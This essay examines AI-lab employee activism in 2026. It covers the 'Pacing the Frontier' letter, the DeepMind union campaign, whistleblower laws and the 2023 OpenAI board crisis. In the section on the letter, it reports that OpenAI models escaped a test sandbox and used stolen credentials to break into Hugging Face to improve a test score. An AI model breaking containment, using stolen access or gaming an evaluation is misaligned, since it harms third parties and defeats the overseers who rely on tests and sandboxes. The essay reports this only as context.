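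The letter and the agreement were only a day apart, so the letter almost certainly came too late to affect the terms. The signers made up about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff. Even if all of them had worked at DeepMind, which employs several thousand people, they would have been a small minority there. Google kept the agreement, which was still in force when Sofia Liguori resigned in October.

Staff and owners were more clearly opposed here than over Maven, and the staff got nothing, perhaps partly because fewer people were willing to sign. Google had dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which must have made protest look riskier. The owners also had more to lose by refusing than in 2018, when they gave up one small contract. In 2026 they had just seen the government try to shut Anthropic out of federal work.

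### What the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" requested

The largest letter of 2026 was about the speed of AI research, and its signers addressed it to the American government instead of their employers. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

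*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that society may need a way to slow AI development, because leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and the resulting models could improve faster than people can understand or control them. It also argues that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

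The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down now. Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could sign, as he writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. People who wanted to slow down at once and people who doubted that slowing down would ever be necessary could agree that it should be possible.

The government could already delay a model's release. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full launch of another. Neither measure would stop a lab from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is what worried the signers. To pace this work, a government would have to know what was happening inside the labs, including foreign ones. Some of the experts Nolan mentions envision something like nuclear arms control, in which each side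 checks that the other keeps to the agreement.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording far too mild. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and the engineers would not begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. Soares also objected that "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz found the criticism too harsh but agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous. The ambiguity brought in more signatures but makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer wanted.

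### Who signed it

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, records 1,134 signatures on the first day, of which 867 gave names and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic had the most signers, with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

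The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Of these, only the Anthropic co-founders hold a deciding vote in their company. Pachocki, Chen and Zhao are powerful managers who answer to someone else.

Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask of how much of each workforce had signed by the first evening, with headcounts from LinkedIn.

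| Company | Share who had signed | Signers | Headcount on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The figure for Anthropic is probably a little low. LinkedIn listed more employees in July than the 5,300 the company reported at the end of September, even though the company grew in between, so the true share was probably above 10%. The figure for Google DeepMind is too high because the 199 signers came from all over Google, including its cloud business, while the headcount is for DeepMind alone. The signers were about 0.1% of all Alphabet employees.

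About 4% of employees across the three companies signed, close to the 4.7% who signed the Maven letter. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter demanding the return of their chief executive, a far higher share than for either of the other letters.

Some of the signers had little else in common. They included Jacob Coxon and Liguori, who both resigned that autumn, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic. Coxon and Amodei could ask the government for the same thing while disagreeing about whether Anthropic should race in the meantime.

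The anonymous signatures are hard to interpret. Almost a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names, even though an employee whose company was supportive had little to fear from the company. Some may not yet have known what their company would say, and others may have worried about the government or strangers online.

### How the companies and the government responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day. OpenAI said AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told journalists on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Mowshowitz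 mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta.

The letter therefore fails the test for diverging interests at the two labs where most of its signers worked. The signers addressed their request to the government, so whether the letter shows that they have power depends mostly on the government's response.

Trump's first response was unfavourable. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When asked about it the next day, Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He said there could be some guardrails but did not specify any.

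On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, with outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

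The signers wanted an international effort to build tools for slowing everyone together, but the accord deals with how each American company checks itself. A hotline that the White House agreed with China for reporting AI incidents comes a little closer because it is international. It would help the two governments talk after something has gone wrong, but it would not let either one verify that the other's labs had slowed down. By early December, the signers had got a good deal of public discussion but no pacing tools.

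### Anthropic's own delay

Anthropic did commit immediately to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, without waiting for its rivals. This is the first of three steps set out in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the letter's phrase and links to the letter. The next steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

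In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

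Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. If a lab took 90 days to get from one model to the next and could do nothing useful while it waited, a 14-day pause would lengthen the cycle by about 16% and a 90-day pause would double it. The real effect would be smaller in both cases because researchers can keep working with older models.

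Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Investors do not seem to have expected this delay to cost shareholders much, and some may have thought it would make the company more valuable. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the delay was only part of the news.

It is hard to say how much employees influenced this. Amodei's stated reasons do not include pressure from them. But Axios had reported in November that people at Anthropic were debating whether to train stronger models at all, and more than 500 of them had signed a letter about pacing. Both would make a delay easier for an executive to announce and perhaps harder to avoid.

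### Did staff lead the owners, or the owners use the staff?

The case that staff led the owners rests mostly on timing. OpenAI's endorsement and both of Amodei's essays came after the letter. More than a thousand people at competing companies had also endorsed a view that executives might have thought too risky to state. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. "We Will Not Be Divided" also aimed to establish common knowledge, but the approach worked better in July because it didn't depend on the owners turning down a contract.

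At Anthropic, however, the owners acted before the staff. Axios notes that on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter, the company had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. OpenAI's leaders helped with the letter's text. Staff could have led the owners at Google or Meta, but the only later step both companies are known to have taken is the White House accord, which asks for much less than the letter.

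A more cynical reading is that owners used their staff. A request from a thousand worried researchers is more persuasive in Washington than the same request from a chief executive, and this one required nothing of the companies. Rules on pacing could also protect the leading labs from new competitors. OpenAI's behaviour gives this reading some support. It also signed a letter organised by Microsoft and dated 24 July, in which 235 companies argued against restricting models whose weights anyone can download. Such models would be among the hardest things to pace, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Willison describes both letters.

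In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when new recruits had joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asked them to say so to the companies they had turned down. After a few did, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. If this is accurate, engineers have real influence through their choice of employer, but in this case an owner directed it at his competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other labs about what recruits care about.

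The cynical reading does not explain the signers very well. Owners may well have found the letter useful, but the signers had their own reasons for wanting it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the letter that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive. That is much stronger than OpenAI's own statement, which put the need for pacing at some point in the future. People like Coxon and Liguori were also willing to criticise their employers in public and leave.

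Most of the evidence fits a third explanation, that staff and owners share a problem that no single lab can solve. Axios compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to pace their research or race. The numbers measure how good each result is for the first lab.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab paces | 3 | 0 |
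| Lab races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the lab gets one point more by racing. The rival has the same choices and reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pacing. Now suppose an inspector detects racing with probability v, and a lab that is caught pays a penalty F. Racing stops being worthwhile when:

v × F > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be worth more than two points. The signers asked for roughly this kind of system, since technical tools would raise v, the share of violations caught, and governance tools would set F, the penalty. An engineer with shares and an owner at the same lab would both gain from it, which explains why they could sign the same letter.

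The six-week delay suggests that the dilemma is less strict than this and that a lab can do some pacing alone. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted it without a promise from anyone else. Staff and owners might still disagree a great deal about how much pacing their own lab should do. A letter asking one company to slow down for six months, whatever its rivals did, would be a much better test of diverging interests than "Pacing the Frontier", because Amodei could not sign it and then wait for the government to act.

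| Letter | Request and addressee | Signers as a share of staff | Reply | Position in December 2026 | Did owners oppose it? | Did the outcome change and last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should leave the project and never build warfare technology | About 4.7% of Alphabet | Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build weapons | Google has dropped the pledge and works with the Pentagon | Yes, at first | Changed, and lasted almost seven years |
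| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse the terms Anthropic refused | About 0.4% of Alphabet and 2% of OpenAI | OpenAI signed its own agreement, then added wording on surveillance | Both companies have made agreements with the Pentagon | Yes, judging by what they signed | Slightly, at OpenAI |
| Classified work, April 2026 | Google should refuse all classified military work | About 0.3% of Alphabet | Press reports of a signed deal came the next day | Google has kept the deal | Yes | No |
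| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support international tools for pacing AI | About 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 0.1% of Alphabet | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | A voluntary accord and a hotline with China, but no pacing tools | No, at OpenAI and Anthropic | Not yet in government; Anthropic has delayed one model, for reasons of its own |

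## Unions, whistleblower law and the right to refuse work

The employees who won Google's weapons pledge in 2018 had no way to enforce it. A legal right is more durable because a court or tribunal can uphold it even after a lab stops worrying about resignations and bad press. AI engineers have sought rights to bargain as a group, to disclose what their employers are doing, and to refuse certain work. Staff at Google DeepMind in London have gone furthest, campaigning for what would be the first union at a frontier lab.

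### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The campaign began when Google removed the pledge in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Staff joined the tech branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which is better known for representing postal workers. In spring 2026, its members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would allow the union to negotiate for a whole group of employees, including non-members.

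Only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) took part in that vote, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of voters. It is not surprising that nearly all the people who had already joined a union wanted it recognised, and their vote is a poor guide to what their colleagues wanted.

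On 5 May the CWU and Unite, a larger general union, asked Google to recognise them voluntarily. Google declined two weeks later but offered to meet through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. This opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which both sides could agree to extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that Google had left the talks to personnel staff who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question. On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that the staff had not yet voted,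 and organisers expect a ballot in the coming months.

### How a British union wins recognition

The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* describes the legal route:

1. The union writes to the employer and names the group of workers it wants to represent, called the bargaining unit.
2. If the employer refuses or talks fail, the union applies to the committee, which decides whether to accept the application.
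3. The two sides agree on the bargaining unit, or the committee decides it.
4. The committee may recognise the union without a ballot if more than half the unit are members. If it holds a ballot, the union needs a majority of the votes cast.
5. The two sides agree on how they will bargain, or the committee imposes a procedure.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made union recognition easier to win from 6 April 2026, a month before the DeepMind request. Under the old rules, according to the law firm Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a union needed 10% of the bargaining unit as members and evidence that a majority would probably support recognition. If there was a ballot, it also needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit. The tribunal, the Central Arbitration Committee, announced in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026)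 that the act had removed the 40% rule and the need for evidence of majority support. The act kept the 10% membership test but gave ministers the power to lower it.

The DeepMind organisers hope that more than half of 1,200 staff will vote. If 601 people voted and 301 of them said yes, the union would win with the support of a quarter of the staff. The old rule would have required 480 yes votes. Google would have to recognise the union after such a narrow win, but it would have little reason to fear a strike.

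Once the committee accepts an application, the same union cannot apply again for much the same group for three years. If the staff vote no, the unions may have to wait until around the end of 2029 to apply again. By then, AI could be doing much of the research that makes these employees hard to replace.

Union recognition has been hard to win among other technology workers. Employees of the video game company Rockstar voted against it in November (Kerr, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*, 2026). In May 2025, the CWU applied to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee declared that the union was not entitled to represent them (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

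A union and an employer can also disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit. The CWU's tech branch and the employer of Wikimedia's British staff went to a tribunal hearing after failing to agree about managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). DeepMind could easily have the same dispute, since many of its managers still do technical work. Reports differ on the size of the DeepMind unit. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, the CWU says more than 1,000 at the London offices, and Steinhorn says 1,200.

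The CWU and Unite also have a rival union, Prospect. On 2 November, three days after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let Prospect recruit in its British offices. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). These ordinary workplace interests may appeal to many of Google's 7,000 British staff who have no strong opinion about the Pentagon.

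### Pay, hours and holidays

Even if the CWU and Unite win their ballot, the law would only require Google to bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays. Google would also have to consult them about staff training.

The campaigners' main demands are that Google stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

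According to Steinhorn, Google says employees cannot use collective bargaining to negotiate over which contracts the company signs or which technologies it builds. The tribunal cannot impose bargaining on these subjects, but the statute only sets a minimum, and an employer can voluntarily agree to bargain over anything. The unions therefore lost their best chance of a broader agreement when Google refused in May.

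The unions present recognition as a way to win a democratic voice at work, and the organisers told colleagues they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". Their formal requests have to be narrower, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* covers only bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

A recognised union could still try to trade pay for a right to refuse military work. Suppose 1,200 staff earn an average of £200,000 and the union offers to give up a 3% pay rise. That would save Google £7.2 million a year. The saving might be enough to secure a limited right to be excused, but it is very little to a company of Alphabet's size and would hardly persuade it to stop working with the Pentagon.

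A strike would put more pressure on Google. Nolan reports that the wider campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. But British law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as pay or the allocation of duties. It would probably not protect a strike to make Google cancel a contract, but it would be more likely to protect one over whether engineers must work on that contract.

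The law therefore protects engineers best on the subjects where most of them already do well, and leaves lab owners to decide what engineers build.

### Unions in American tech

In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other occupations, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn. American unions usually have to win a majority at a particular company or workplace, and the law excludes supervisors, which could rule out many research managers. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, a broader list than Britain's, but management can generally choose products and customers without bargaining.

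*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 44 American tech workers and union staff who had tried to organise their workplaces. It notes that many foreign engineers hold visas tied to their employer, so losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. This affects frontier labs too, because they recruit researchers worldwide. It also cites research showing that people who take part in ethical protests at work are much more likely to join union drives, as seems to have happened at DeepMind. Because all the interviewees were organisers, the study cannot show how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

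The Alphabet Workers Union does not need a majority of workers to join. A little over 200 Google employees launched it in January 2021, and anyone at Alphabet can join, including contractors. Sum and colleagues note that a minority union like this cannot negotiate collective agreements, and Google has no duty to bargain with it. The union can publicise complaints and organise protests, such as a rally for job protections in July 2026.

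The union has helped some contractors win formal votes. In 2023 a group in Texas who worked on YouTube Music voted 41 to 0 for recognition. Google refused to bargain, saying their employer was the outsourcing company Cognizant. The workers lost their jobs the following year when their contract ended. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, unlike these contractors, but they may not be as united.

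### Contracts that forbid criticism

Employees who want to warn outsiders about a lab may first have to find out what they have promised not to say. The OpenAI exit papers that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024 contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. They also barred signers from disclosing that the clause existed.

After the news site Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. OpenAI may never have meant to take back shares, but someone with most of their wealth in them could hardly have risked criticising the company.

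In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to do four things:

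- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets
- not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed

The last request was the hardest for owners to accept. A lab has good reasons to keep its training methods and security weaknesses secret, and an employee who goes to the press may misjudge what is safe to reveal. But a lab that controls every channel for complaints can suppress those that would hurt its share price.

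Two years later, DeepMind staff protested against a clause that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, even after they resigned. Sofia Liguori published the clause when she resigned, and colleagues then checked whether their own contracts contained the same words. Liguori had been prepared for Google to fire her, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

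Breese reports that Google relented in early November, when an executive told British staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) adds that Google dropped such restrictions for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. By December it was considering amending those too. An amendment would protect staff better than the executive's assurance, which Google could withdraw.

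### Who the law protects, and for telling whom

California's SB 53 is the main American law written for whistleblowers at frontier labs. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish or contractually silence a protected employee who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

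The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over them or the problem. The largest labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to the lab's directors. These rules meet part of the second request in "A Right to Warn", but do not require an independent body to hear complaints.

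| Law | Who it protects | What they can disclose | To whom | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the lab | In force since January 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law and failures to deal with substantial dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | A bill, still in committee at the end of 2025 |
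| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employers and authorities, or the public in limited cases | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
| British whistleblowing law | Employees and many agency workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety | Employers and regulators, or the press under stricter conditions | In force since 1999 |

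Suppose a California lab is about to release a model that gave testers detailed help with a biological weapon. A safety researcher who tested it, a product engineer who read the results and a contractor who rated the answers all want to warn someone. SB 53 protects the safety researcher if they tell the attorney general. It does not protect the product engineer, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law and show reasonable grounds to think the lab was breaking a law. The contractor works for another company and has even less protection. SB 53 would not protect any of them if they told a newspaper.

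The federal bill would cover all three if its final wording included the staff of outside firms. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the lab has broken no law. "A Right to Warn" described this gap in existing protections. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up this protection.

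The European directive protects the widest range of people, but only for reporting breaches of EU law. It lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. National courts in the EU enforce it, so it is of little use to an engineer whose employer retaliates in San Francisco.

British law overrides any contract term that would prevent DeepMind's London staff from making a protected disclosure, so the lifelong clause could not have lawfully stopped a researcher from reporting a danger to the right regulator. Compensation for dismissed whistleblowers is also uncapped, which matters to people with large sums in unvested shares. But someone who thinks a lawful contract with the Pentagon is immoral is expressing an opinion rather than reporting wrongdoing. British law probably wouldn't protect that opinion, and the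 clause would have applied to it.

### Refusing the work itself

An engineer who cannot stop a project may still want to refuse to work on it. DeepMind's campaigners want a right to withdraw their work from technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. An employee who refuses a lawful instruction usually risks dismissal. British law protects people who refuse to work because of serious and imminent danger, but this protection was written for hazards such as unsafe machinery and would be hard to apply to a model that an army might misuse next year.

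In the earlier example of an engineer who objects to a launch, a 5% chance of dismissal put $200,000 of expected wealth at risk. A right to refuse that a tribunal would enforce could remove most of that cost. It would suit engineers who mainly want to avoid doing the work themselves, but not those who think their lab should not do military work at all, because the lab could give the work to someone else unless too many engineers refused.

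Medicine shows how difficult it is to define a right to refuse work. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody with a conscientious objection has to "participate" in an abortion, except in an emergency. Two Glasgow midwives argued that this also excused them from supervising and supporting the staff who carried out abortions. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the right covered only hands-on participation.

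A similar rule at DeepMind would excuse an engineer from adapting Gemini to choose targets. It would probably not excuse the much larger group who train Gemini for every customer, including the Pentagon. A broader rule would let any of them refuse to work on the company's main product, and Google would be very unlikely to agree to that.

The campaigners' demand for an independent ethics body deals with this problem more directly, because such a body could judge how Google uses a general model after engineers have built it. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019, then dissolved it nine days later after more than 2,000 employees objected to one member. A new body would need legal powers that Google could not take away, and British bargaining law does not require the company even to discuss those powers.

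## Board conflicts and the side employees take

In 2023 OpenAI already had a body with legal power over the company and a duty to consider more than profit, which is much of what the DeepMind campaigners want. The nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive or dissolve the company, according to Huet's *OpenAI Part 5*. Its directors had to put humanity's safety above the company's success, according to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. When the board fired Sam Altman that November, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back.

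### Five days in November 2023

Six people sat on the board. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three members from outside the company were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

Sutskever had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the outside directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department saw no need for a safety review of a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's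 memo also covered that model, but he admitted under oath in 2025 that he knew about the matter only second-hand.

On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed Altman's dismissal and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned. Three top researchers resigned after him, according to the podcast *Artificial* (2024).

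*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting soon afterwards in which Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain Altman's dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Sutskever testified that the executives also told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. By 18 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing a new company for Altman's team. He offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

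The board refused to reinstate Altman on Sunday 19 November and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Staff responded with a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back. About 500 people had signed by early Monday morning. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed it.

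Altman's return was settled late on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Nadella testified that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, though its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the outgoing directors had formally appointed the new ones.

Much of this detail became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business that enriched insiders. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether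 the old board had been right about Altman. The testimony was given under oath, but Musk's lawyers called several of the critics, and Musk owns a rival lab.

### Why nearly everyone signed

There are five common explanations for the letter, and they predict different things.

| Main reason for signing | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Financial stake | People with more equity are keener to sign, and few want to move unless the new employer replaces it |
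| Loyalty to Altman | People take personal risks for Altman and would follow him to another company |
| Distrust of an unexplained decision | People demand reasons, and those who know the board's evidence are less likely to sign |
| Peer pressure | Reluctant people sign once most colleagues have, and fewer would do so in secret |
| Fear of collapse | People who distrust Altman sign anyway to keep the company together |

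When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more, from employees and other holders at a valuation of $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive indicated that the sale would go ahead only if Altman returned. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it resumed as soon as he did. If employees had been the only sellers, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each.

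The prospect of cash that winter can't explain all the signatures, though. OpenAI had started the year with about 375 employees, so roughly 395 of the 770 were new. Even if all 23 people who didn't sign were new, 94% of the new staff signed. Few of them can have had many shares ready to sell, but their unvested equity would be worth little if OpenAI collapsed.

Carter (2023) favours loyalty as the explanation in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, because some signers needed their jobs to stay in the United States. But by then Microsoft had told the staff it would hire all of them, and other companies were trying to recruit them too, as Jones (2023) describes in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. Brockman and the three researchers who resigned on the first day are better evidence of loyalty, because they left before Microsoft had promised anyone a job. A Business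 Insider report, which Best of AI summarises, found that most employees didn't really want to work at Microsoft and that the threat was largely a bluff. Many doubted that Microsoft would match their equity, which fits financial interest better than loyalty to Altman.

In their letter, the signers objected to the board's conduct, writing that it had produced no evidence for its allegations and that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees" (quoted in PYMNTS). Altman likewise testified that the board had given him little justification (Quartz, 2026). The board told employees almost nothing. Meanwhile, McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

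Murati could have corrected this, since she had supplied much of the evidence. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that she had, and was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind" (Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Murati said her criticisms had been entirely about management.

Still, a fuller explanation might not have saved the board. Murati and Sutskever knew its evidence better than anyone, yet both signed the letter. Distrust of an unexplained decision therefore doesn't account for their signatures, though it may account for hundreds of others.

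Sutskever seems to have acted out of fear that OpenAI would collapse. At the trial he said he had not wanted the company to be destroyed, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He also denied worrying about losing his equity, though he still has a financial stake in the company. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who later left, similarly testified that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Campbell was a witness against Altman and had no obvious reason to make her support for him sound better, though people sometimes describe their motives as better than they were.

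Peer pressure probably mattered most for the later signatures. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. Toner said in 2024 that staff feared Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, and that they had heard of only two options, his return or the end of the company (Zeff (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). The first 500 signers can't have been following a near-unanimous crowd, but the next 247 could see one forming, and anyone who held out would be one of very few non-signers if Altman returned.

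A single employee could have had all five motives, so I wouldn't choose one as the explanation. Fear of collapse fits the most cases, including people who knew the evidence and people who distrusted Altman. But that fear is hard to separate from financial interest, because a collapse would have wiped out everyone's equity.

### What Microsoft's offer changed

An employee's fear of collapse depends on what colleagues are expected to do. Let V be the value to one employee of working at an intact OpenAI under a new chief executive, f the share of colleagues that employee expects to stay, and M the value of the best job elsewhere. If OpenAI is worth less to the employee as others leave, the employee stays when:

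f × V > M

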